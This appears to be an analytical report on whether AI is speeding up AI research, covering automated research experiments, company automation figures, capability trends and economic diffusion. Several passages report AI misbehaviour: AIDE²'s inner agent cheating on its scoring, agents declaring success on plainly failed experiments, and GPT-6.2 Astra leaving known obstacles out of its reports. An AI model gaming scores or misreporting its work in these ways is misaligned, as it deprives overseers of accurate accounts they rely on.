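The agents in these runs worked alone, whereas most AI researchers now work with AI. METR measured the effect of such help in a 2025 randomised trial that is now mainly of historical interest. Sixteen experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025, though they believed the tools had saved them time. A follow-up that METR reported in February 2026 suggested time savings of about 18% for programmers from the original trial and 4% for new recruits, but both results were also consistent with no effect. By then, many programmers were unwilling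 to do certain tasks without AI, so the follow-up probably missed some of the work where AI helps most. METR now says it is very difficult to run an accurate experiment of this kind.

### Repairing known faults in models

Agents have also done research on AI safety. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten faults that public tests can already measure, such as deception and flattering the user. Agents had to devise training methods and data that reduced a fault on several tests at once without making the model much less capable. The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had not trained for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

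For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop a method for the same tests, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. But the researchers had only one attempt each, while the agents could see their scores and change course. The comparison also uses only the best of the agents' methods. If each attempt by an agent had a 10% chance of beating a particular researcher's method, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts would beat it is 88%. The study shows that agents can search successfully for a fix when they can see how they score, but not that they have better ideas than people, who might have done much better with the same opportunity to test and revise.

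Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from did not improve their results. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues take this to suggest that the agents may not need guidance from experts. It may also mean that an untested idea from a single day's work is of little use, whoever has it. People had already done much of the research by identifying the ten faults and building the tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on safety questions without clear tests, the agents' work could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

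### Weco's claim of recursive self-improvement

None of these agents was trying to improve itself. In July 2026 the start-up Weco AI announced what it called the first evidence of recursive self-improvement, from a system named AIDE². Weco sells a research agent, AIDE, which writes many versions of a program, tests them and builds on the most promising. In AIDE², an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner research agent and keeps the changes that score well.

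Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) describes a system that ran unattended for eight days and produced a research agent that beat one experts had tuned by hand for two years. The system's outer agent took about 100 steps, according to AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026). The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) reports seven versions of the inner agent and says its cheating rate fell from 63% to 34% because the outer loop judged it on a measure the agent couldn't see.

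The improvements were to the harness, the software that controls what a language model tries next and what it remembers. Rewriting a harness doesn't retrain the model inside it, so the system becomes better organised but its underlying intelligence stays the same. This can improve results a lot, as Locus showed, but Good had a more intelligent machine in mind, and Ord expects gains of this kind to run out quickly.

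The process may also not have been fully recursive, because the same outer agent made all the improvements to the inner agent. For the loop to close, the improved inner agent would have to take over the outer agent's job and do it better. A hundred steps by the same outer agent are a long search for a good program, which is useful but not recursive. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that the field uses the same terms for very different ambitions, from a model that revises its own answers to AI that conducts AI research.

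The evidence is Weco's account of its own product, and nobody outside the company is known to have repeated the experiment. The comparison of eight days with two years also uses calendar time, so it doesn't account for how many hours the experts worked or how many experiments the machine ran. For now, AIDE² plausibly shows that an agent can improve another agent's harness, but it is rather weak evidence for anything more.

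### Open-ended research

In all the work so far, someone had already decided what counted as better. Researchers usually have to decide that themselves, along with which experiment would answer the question and whether a surprising result is real. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could make these decisions, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave agents the central questions of two strong papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors graded the results.

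The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

Two papers provide little evidence about whether agents' true success rate is nearer 5% or 40%. Even an agent that succeeded on half of all such questions would fail on both a quarter of the time. But the two failures do make it unlikely that agents can nearly always do this work, since an agent with a 90% success rate would fail on both only 1% of the time.

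The graders may also have been biased. They had spent a long time on one way of answering the question and could easily undervalue a different approach. They also knew which work came from a machine, and may not have wanted to find that it had matched their own in six days. But they knew the problem better than anyone and could spot mistakes that a hurried reviewer would miss. Kirgis and colleagues chose them because ordinary peer review is overstretched and partly a matter of luck. A further study could have outside experts grade the human and machine papers without knowing which was which. It would also need to have other researchers attempt the same questions in six days, to show how much of the failure came from the agents and how much from the deadline.

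Agents in an earlier study failed in similar ways, which makes it less likely that bias explains the whole result. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have a chain of six AI agents produce a machine-learning paper from start to finish. Three attempts broke down while the agents were carrying out the plan or evaluating the results. The fourth produced a paper that passed review at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI system as first author. The agents tended to fall back on familiar methods from their training data, drift from the plan when it got difficult, and declare success when an experiment had plainly failed. Four attempts are also a small sample, and the models were older than those Kirgis and colleagues used.

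Declaring success too early would be especially damaging in a self-improvement loop, where each round builds on the last. Der Spiegel (2026) reports the view that an open-ended loop may stop after its first round if the AI can't tell whether what it has developed is any good.

### One turn and many

Each of these experiments covers at most one turn of the loop, in which an existing AI system does some research and somebody measures the result. The loop requires agents that can improve something, and it now seems clear that they can improve training methods when the results are scored automatically. But in PostTrainBench the improved model is a small one that never goes on to do research itself, and nobody used the faster NanoGPT recipe to train the next agent. Scores rose from 9.9% to 44.7% mainly because AI companies released better models, and the scores don't show how much earlier agents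 contributed to that improvement.

A self-improvement loop compounds only if the improved system is better at making the next improvement. Two agents might each make themselves 10% better in the first round. One might then gain 11%, 12% and 13% in later rounds, and the other 9%, 8% and 7%. A test that stops after one round gives the same result for both.

An experiment could test whether an agent's improvements feed back into research. In one run, the agent would improve itself for ten rounds on a fixed budget per round, with the latest version in charge each time. In a second run with the same budget, the original agent would stay in charge for all ten rounds. If the first run's lead over the second grew each round, the improvements would be feeding back into research. The second run is necessary because gains can shrink as the easy ideas run out, even while the agent is getting better at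 finding ideas.

Weco's set-up could be adapted to do this for harnesses fairly cheaply. Doing it for the underlying model would mean training a new model every round. If each training run took as long as GPT-4.5's, ten rounds would take two and a half to four and a half years.

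## The measured pace of AI progress as AI does more of the research

AI companies already use each model to help build the next, so their records cover more rounds of this process than any experiment does. If AI is taking over AI research and its work adds much, those records should show capability rising faster now than when people did nearly all the research. In 2026 AI's share of the research rose very quickly, while general capability kept rising at about the pace it had reached in 2024.

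### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In a September 2026 post, it introduced an index that rates its research and engineering work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale measures how much of the work AI does, from none (AL0) to all (AL5). Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic's Claude models "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

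| Level | What Claude does | Share of the work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Everything, from finding the problem to putting the solution into use | None |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a broad instruction, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | At least 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Less than that, or nothing | Under 10% |

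Anthropic measured its own work with an index that it calls a prototype and built from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Its own models made the ratings, and a model reading a Slack thread could easily miss the conversation in which somebody chose the experiment or spotted the mistake. The series goes back to August 2025, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. If the ratings were wrong in the same way throughout, the steep rise would still be informative even if the 26% figure was inaccurate.

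AI's share of the work doesn't measure its contribution to progress, though. Suppose a team runs 74 experiments a month, and Claude then runs 26 more that nobody would have bothered with before. Claude now leads 26% of the experiments, but the team's own work goes no faster, and the extra experiments may be the least useful.

Even real savings in staff time would speed up research less than one might expect. Suppose, generously, that the work Claude leads takes no human time, the work it collaborates on takes half as long, and the rest takes as long as before. Staff would then work 2.4 times as fast. If labour makes up a third of research effort and the chip supply stays the same, total effort would rise by only about a third.

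Anthropic's figures for code are larger but harder to interpret. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), it argued that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development, and gave internal evidence. Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Lines merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

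Lines of code measure volume, and somebody has to check the code. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic. This is the kind of bottleneck Thorstad described, and the amount of code to review grows as Claude writes more.

Anthropic also gives each new model the same test, which is to make a program that trains a small language model run as fast as possible on an ordinary processor. Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, lists the average results:

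| Model | Date | Speed-up over the starting code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52 times |

The models' gains are impressive, but they aren't accelerating. The speed-up doubled about every 2.4 months between the first two models, every 3.5 months between the next two, and every 2.5 months after that. A human researcher would need an estimated four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast, which suggests the starting code was easy to improve. In the NanoGPT contest, where people had already removed most of the waste, Claude Opus 4.8 gained only about 1.5%.

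One of Anthropic's comparisons concerns judgement, which agents lacked in the open-ended experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than Anthropic's researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. This would be important if it holds up outside the company, although choosing the next step in a project is a narrower skill than choosing the project.

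OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's chief scientist regards GPT-6 Astra as the intern he had wanted, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. But over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in.

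In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, but it could have grown from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, and these would have very different implications for the pace of research.

OpenAI made a stronger claim in November, when it classed GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it had released to reach its "High" level for AI self-improvement, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Its 2025 safety framework defined that level as roughly equivalent, compared with 2024, to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI also found that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. In research, these omissions could waste much of the time the model saves.

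Outsiders have checked little of this. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that automated research with its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of catastrophe, but did so before Anthropic published the index. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary" releases by companies. Anthropic has said it will let independent evaluators work inside the company, which could help.

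### What happened to capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows one clear acceleration, and it came before AI led any measurable share of research. Leading models gained about 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and 15.3 afterwards, according to AIgazine's account of Epoch's data. The pace has barely changed since. Epoch estimated it at 14 points a year, using data up to September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 about thirteen months after GPT-5, which Epoch set at 150, a rise of nearly 16 points a year.

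The method behind the index should be able to detect another acceleration. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated each model's ability from its benchmark results without using its release date or the computing power used to train it, so the method doesn't force progress into a straight line. Scores shift a little whenever Epoch refits the index, and Epoch changed the statistical model in November 2026, so comparing rates of progress within one edition is safer than comparing scores from different editions.

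A high score on the index doesn't guarantee that a model can do useful work, because developers can train models to do well on benchmarks. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest ECI scores. The index may therefore overstate what models can contribute to research, since research tasks are more like Epoch's work than like exam questions.

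METR's time horizons show a similar acceleration. The table uses the rounded horizons in Clark's essay.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Months per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | about 2 |

The last figure rests on two models released two months apart, so it is weak evidence of further acceleration. The others fit the ECI well. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 8.1 points a year means a doubling every 7.4 months, and 15.3 points a year means one every 3.9 months.

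We can no longer tell from METR's tasks whether the doubling time is still falling. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview has reached that limit. To measure longer horizons, METR needs more tasks that the best models often fail. With only ten tasks longer than 16 hours, a model with a true success rate of 70% on them would, by luck alone, pass five or fewer about 15% of the time and nine or ten about 15% of the time. Five passes would suggest a horizon of about the length of those tasks, while nine would suggest a far longer one.

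Cybersecurity is the main exception to the steady trend. In 2026, models scored above the earlier trend on cyber tasks from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models. A computer can check whether an attack on a test system worked, and Cunningham and colleagues expect narrow acceleration to appear first in skills that can be checked this way. But the results would look the same if companies had trained their models harder on programming, which doesn't require AI to do any of the research.

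### What chips, staff and spending explain

Measuring AI's contribution requires subtracting the progress that companies would have made without it. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that algorithmic efficiency has grown about threefold a year. In their calibration, doubling either one adds about 4.5 ECI points, so quadrupling computing power every year adds 9 points a year and tripling efficiency adds 7. Together they add 16 points a year, which is almost exactly what the index has been gaining.

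On these figures, larger training runs and the old rate of algorithmic progress are enough to explain the trend, without any extra acceleration from AI. The close match is partly luck. Companies have published little about the computing power behind their models since 2024. Newer models also tend to have both more computing power and better algorithms, so the 4.5 points attributed to computing power may include some of the effect of better algorithms. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho has estimated, algorithms alone would add 15 points, which would account for almost the whole trend.

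The same calculation shows how much help from AI could go unnoticed. In the generous example above, Claude raised total research effort by a third. That would increase the algorithms' contribution from 7 points a year to at most about 9. The increase amounts to one extra point in six months, and estimates of the trend already differ by that much.

Companies have also kept hiring quickly and buying more chips. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. With budgets growing this fast, rapid progress isn't evidence of a self-improvement loop.

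Some of the new computing power is particularly suited to running AI agents. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. So the potential supply of AI researchers is growing faster than the computing power available for their experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, AI could do a larger share of the research without speeding up progress much.

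A single strong model can also be mistaken for an acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) asked whether the results of early 2026 marked a change. He warned that the jump on agentic tasks was only one data point, and that an unusually large and unrepeatable increase in training computation might have caused it. On the calibration above, a model trained with four times the expected computation would score 9 points above the trend, equivalent to about seven months of normal progress. Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress a great deal.

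### The twofold test

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that he called for government regulation and a broader slowdown. Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, whose system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) found no sustained AI-driven doubling in the pace of AI progress.

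The two statements are compatible, because Amodei was saying that the loop exists, while the system card concerns its strength. If the loop made progress 20% faster, his statement would be true, even though the acceleration would be far less than twofold. The finding also fits the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

If computing power keeps adding 9 points a year, AI would have to make algorithmic progress more than three times as fast to double the overall pace. The algorithms' contribution would have to rise from 7 points a year to 23, bringing the total from 16 to 32. If AI only doubled the algorithms' contribution, the index would gain 23 points a year, about 1.4 times as fast as before. That would still be a very important change, but a company that looked only for a doubling could report that it had found no acceleration.

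A doubling would also take time to notice. Leading models normally gain about 4 points in three months, and at twice the pace they would gain about 8. One unusually good model could account for the difference. After a year the gap would be about 15 points, which would be hard to miss. Requiring the acceleration to be sustained avoids false alarms, but the company may then recognise a real one only months after it begins. Anthropic can probably detect an acceleration sooner than outsiders, because it calculates its own version of the index from internal as well as public benchmarks, according to hugobowne's notes on the *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

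Showing that AI caused an acceleration is harder still. By Epoch's figures, progress sped up by a factor of 1.9 in April 2024, when Claude wrote at most a few per cent of Anthropic's code. The first reasoning models appeared later that year, so a new training method is a much more likely cause than automated research. If people made a similar discovery in 2027, the graph would bend upward in the same way, and many observers would probably credit AI.

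The novelist Ramez Naam returned to the subject in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), where he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. A self-improvement loop needs models that get better at research, not just at other benchmarks. But one company's set of tasks is limited evidence, and OpenAI's decision two months later to class GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for self-improvement suggests that the company saw some improvement. Naam's question is a good objection to the claim that an explosion is already under way, but a weaker one to the view that one could start in a few years.

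The steady trend is harder to reconcile with Clark's argument. He thinks most AI research is routine engineering: scaling up a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI could therefore advance the field without radical ideas, though more slowly than with them. If he is right, companies that have handed most of their programming to AI should already be progressing faster. Since progress has stayed steady, either programming wasn't holding them back much, or something else has cancelled out the gain.

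### How a steady trend could conceal AI's contribution

Harder problems could cancel out the speedup from AI doing more of the research. If the return to research is 1, efficiency can keep tripling every year only if research effort also triples. If companies run short of money, chips and recruits, so that their own inputs only double each year, AI could make up the difference and keep efficiency tripling.

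| Year | Effort needed for steady progress | Effort from people and chips | Multiplier AI must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 3.4 |

By year three, AI more than triples research effort, but progress continues at exactly the old rate. Without AI, efficiency growth would have slowed from threefold a year towards twofold. A graph of progress alone would not show AI's contribution.

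This is a sound reason not to infer from steady progress that AI is useless in research. It explains 2026 less convincingly, because the companies' other inputs were still growing about as fast as before. If AI had added a great deal to them, progress should have sped up, unless the problems had also started getting harder at a faster rate. That is possible, for example because the easy gains from reasoning training may be running out. But nobody has measured such a change, and a small contribution from AI is a simpler explanation for the steady pace.

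The delay between research and release is a better reason for caution. Suppose the design of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, mostly reflects research done six months earlier. If the share of work that Claude led rose evenly from 1% in February to 26% in August, it was only about 5% in March. The model's score would then be very weak evidence of what happens when AI leads a quarter of the research. Models released in 2027 will be a much better test.

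Better figures from the companies would help separate AI's contribution to progress from other causes. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of labour. That share should rise as AI replaces researchers' work, but it would also rise if a company bought more chips for experiments, so companies would need to report spending on research agents separately. Todd suggests watching the price of computing, which should rise as better algorithms make each chip more valuable, though growing demand from ordinary customers also raises it.

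The most revealing evidence would come from a company whose staff, experiments and training runs were growing more slowly than before. If its models kept improving at the old rate for a year or two, the leading explanation would be that AI was doing more of the research.

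## How fast AI spreads through firms and the economy

An AI system that can do a job doesn't change that job until someone uses it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would take decades to transform the economy. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They meant that people and institutions adopt new tools at their own speed, and they doubt that adoption is much faster now than in the past.

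### The normal-technology argument

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, making products and adopting them, and they split adoption into two stages. The programming examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find a new method | Large language models | The difficulty of the research |
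| Innovation | Companies turn it into products | An AI code editor | Making the product reliable |
| Early adoption | People learn to use the products | Individuals make simple apps | Habits and learning |
| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and customs change | Software made to fit each user | Getting many people to agree |

Suppose the four stages take one, one, three and ten years, for a total of 15. If AI makes research ten times as fast, it shortens the first stage from a year to about five weeks, but the whole process still takes about 14 years.

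Safety concerns slow the middle stages. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In use, it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Kapoor, Narayanan et al., 2026) reports that agents' reliability has lagged behind their accuracy, and so proposes measuring the two separately. The last stage can stall for reasons unrelated to the technology. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

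Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the later stages limit the speed of invention, because AI developers learn from how their products fail in use. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, surpassed people at chess after about three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because engineers had to put each version on the road before they could improve the next. If all AI worked like this, adoption would set the generation time in Ord's theorem, and an intelligence explosion could go no faster than customers adopted each new version. Steve Newman notes in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* that people who expect fast progress might reply that developers can improve some skills, such as programming, inside the laboratory.

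### Revisions and replies

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They stressed that making a product available doesn't mean people use it much. For nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that a majority of doctors used AI, but it counted uses such as dictating notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

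The example of reasoning models also counts against the guide's argument. OpenAI released GPT-5 with software that chose the right model automatically, and the guide acknowledges that use of reasoning models then rose dramatically. This one product change had its effect within weeks, after a year in which users had not learned to choose reasoning models themselves.

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also withdraw their earlier claim that the feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast is a cognitive bias. Early internet users had years to get used to the technology while prices fell, whereas people today get each new AI capability as soon as it is released and have to keep deciding whether to use it. They think this has made diffusion only slightly faster. They still expect outside obstacles to stop self-improving AI from becoming superintelligent, but they acknowledge in a footnote that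 their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement succeeds. Their forecast is therefore weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion than it first appears.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote in a May newsletter post that their argument about jobs, unlike their argument about misuse, depends on diffusion. A criminal with a capable model doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its procedures. Slow adoption would therefore delay many benefits more than it would delay the harms.

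Newman suggests two reasons the spread of AI might not take decades. Firms had to reorganise jobs around earlier technologies, but a flexible enough AI might fit jobs as they already exist. Firms that adopt AI quickly might also drive out the others, as Uber did by ignoring taxi laws. How long this takes depends on the size of their advantage. Suppose firms built around AI start with 1% of a market. They would reach half of it in about 17 years if their sales grew 30% a year relative to everyone else's, and in less than seven if their relative sales doubled every year.

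oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, disputes the essay's measures of adoption and argues that a change can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. The second point seems right. A transformation that took 30 years could leave people with as little say at the end of it as one that took three.

### Electric factories and software agents

Factory electrification is the classic case of slow diffusion. The economic historian Paul David used it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers hadn't yet done much for productivity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. The big gains came later, when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the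 order of the work, put up cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and just over half around 1920. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

Some of this delay came from the buildings and machines themselves. A working steam factory was worth keeping until it wore out, and replacing it took time. This problem hardly applies to software agents. A firm can rent them by the hour, and they can use the same programs and files as its staff. They can also do part of the reorganising, such as writing code to connect two old databases.

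The rest of the delay came from working out what an electric factory should look like, and agents have less of an advantage there. A firm that gives every clerk an AI assistant but keeps the same chain of approvals is like the factory owner who replaced the engine but kept the shafts. Much of the information an agent would need about a workplace isn't written down. Agents also can't change the law that requires a licensed person to sign, or decide who is liable for their mistakes. In an interview with O'Reilly, Narayanan called this kind of adaptation the slowest stage and saw no reason why self-improving AI should be an exception.

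The comparison is good evidence that there will be a delay but poor evidence about its length, because the forty years after 1882 included a lot of construction. Accounting probably won't take as long to reorganise as steelmaking did. Krugman thinks other episodes deserve equal weight, including the productivity boom after the Second World War, which didn't depend on radical new technology, and the computer-driven boom that began in the 1990s and ended disappointingly early. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) find that disputes about whether AI will transform society depend more on such readings of history than on technical facts.

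### Why a few slow tasks hold back output

Even if AI spreads quickly, output might not rise much. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains this with "weak links", the essential tasks that machines can't yet do. A desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive. The user still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though the computer can invert it almost instantly.

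A firm that designs house extensions might need nine days of desk work and one day on site by a qualified surveyor for each design. With nine desk workers and one surveyor, it finishes one design a day. If an AI system then does all the desk work for free, the firm has automated 90% of its labour and greatly cut its costs, but it still finishes one design a day because the surveyor can visit only one site a day. If the nine desk workers retrained as surveyors, it would finish ten. The gain in output therefore depends on both how much work the machines do and how quickly people can move into the work that machines can't do.

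The effect on the whole economy also depends on how easily one task can substitute for another. The table shows how many times larger output would become if machines supplied some tasks in unlimited amounts and everything else stayed the same.

| Share of spending on those tasks beforehand | Elasticity of substitution 0.5 | Elasticity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 33% | 1.5 | 5 |
| 50% | 2 | 16 |
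| 90% | 10 | 10,000 |

The first row is Jones's own example. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited software would make the country only about 2% richer, assuming an elasticity of 0.5. The assumption matters little for software, but if AI took over half the economy's tasks, output could double or grow to 16 times its size, depending on the elasticity. The transistor comparison suggests that the elasticity is below 1, but doesn't show how far below.

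*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) fits a model of this kind to American data. For any given task, machines' productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's, so automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. Jones and Tonetti estimate that this accounts for around half of past growth (Markus' Academy, *Past Automation and Future AI*, 2026).

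Forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary widely. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites results in which AI makes output 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In Jones's fastest scenario, the economy is growing at 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, mainly because he thinks automation will happen sooner. Both sides can accept that weak links limit growth and still disagree about when machines will take over the last essential tasks, and data from the past seventy years can't settle the question. Jones himself expects modest effects for the next decade or two but thinks it distinctly possible that growth will eventually accelerate, according to Conversable Economist's summary of his published article,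 *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

### When automation does produce explosive growth

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the conditions for explosive growth. The outcome depends on whether machines can do every essential task and whether they do research in addition to production.

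If the elasticity is below 1 and people remain necessary for some tasks, growth can't explode. Automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year produces steady exponential growth. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year eventually gives growth of 2% a year, about the American rate for the past 150 years, and automating 5% a year gives about 10%. So AI could raise growth fivefold by automating tasks five times as fast, but growth would keep accelerating only if automation kept speeding up.

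If machines can do everything needed to produce goods, including making more machines, the limit disappears. Suppose a dollar's worth of machines produces 33 cents of output a year, better technology raises that figure by 1% a year, the economy reinvests 20% of its output, and 5% of the machines wear out annually. Growth is about 2.6% a year at the start, 7% after 50 years and 14% after a century. Economists call this explosive growth because the growth rate rises without limit, although output stays finite at every date and growth would not look explosive in the first decade.

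Growth can become singular when machines also do the research. As in Jones's model of partly automated research, this doesn't require full automation if the elasticity is exactly 1. In a simplified version of the condition, output reaches infinity in finite time if

machines' share of research tasks > β × people's share of production tasks

β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With Jones's rough figure of 3 for the American economy, growth becomes singular once machines do more than three-quarters of the tasks in both research and production. If β were 1, the threshold would be half. Ord's warning about generation times still applies, because new machines in the equations can start work as soon as somebody pays for them.

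In the model, weak links delay an explosion until machines can do nearly everything, or prevent it if some essential task always needs a person. A single task that machines can't do is decisive if the elasticity is below 1 but makes no difference if it is 1, so economists who agree on most of the facts can still make very different forecasts.

### Adoption so far

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. About 18% said they did in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. If the odds that a firm uses AI keep rising at that rate, half of American firms will use it by about the end of 2029. That would be much faster than electrification, but the Bureau counts a firm as a user even if it uses AI very little.

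Yotzov and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed more than 5,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Around 70% of the firms used AI, a far higher share than in the Census survey, which shows how much estimates depend on the choice of firms and the wording of the question. The executives used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week, and over 80% of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year. In an economy growing at 2%, that would be a welcome improvement but not an explosion. Executives may also be poor judges of an effect this small.

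The most useful evidence comes from programming, because AI agents work best there. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. Releases would rise by 30% if writing code made up about 36% of the work of producing a release and became 2.8 times as fast, while everything else took as long as before. This calculation is only illustrative, since 180% is the top of the range and more coding activity can mean more clutter. Downloads may have lagged because of another bottleneck, the limited time people have for trying new software.

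AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than any of this suggests. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion. Reuters, citing a single source, reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Both recent figures are uncertain, but customers are clearly paying for AI. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*. A year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that its early growth slowed sharply after 100 million users, and that it took about another year to reach 200 million. It has since grown to six times that number, so it was far from its peak when growth slowed.

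They would answer that the number of users is a poor measure of how much people use AI, and the early data support them. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The essay estimates that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour spent with AI produced about a quarter more than an hour without it. At that rate, using AI for every working hour would produce a one-time productivity gain of about 25%. Growth beyond that would need better models, or agents that work on their own.

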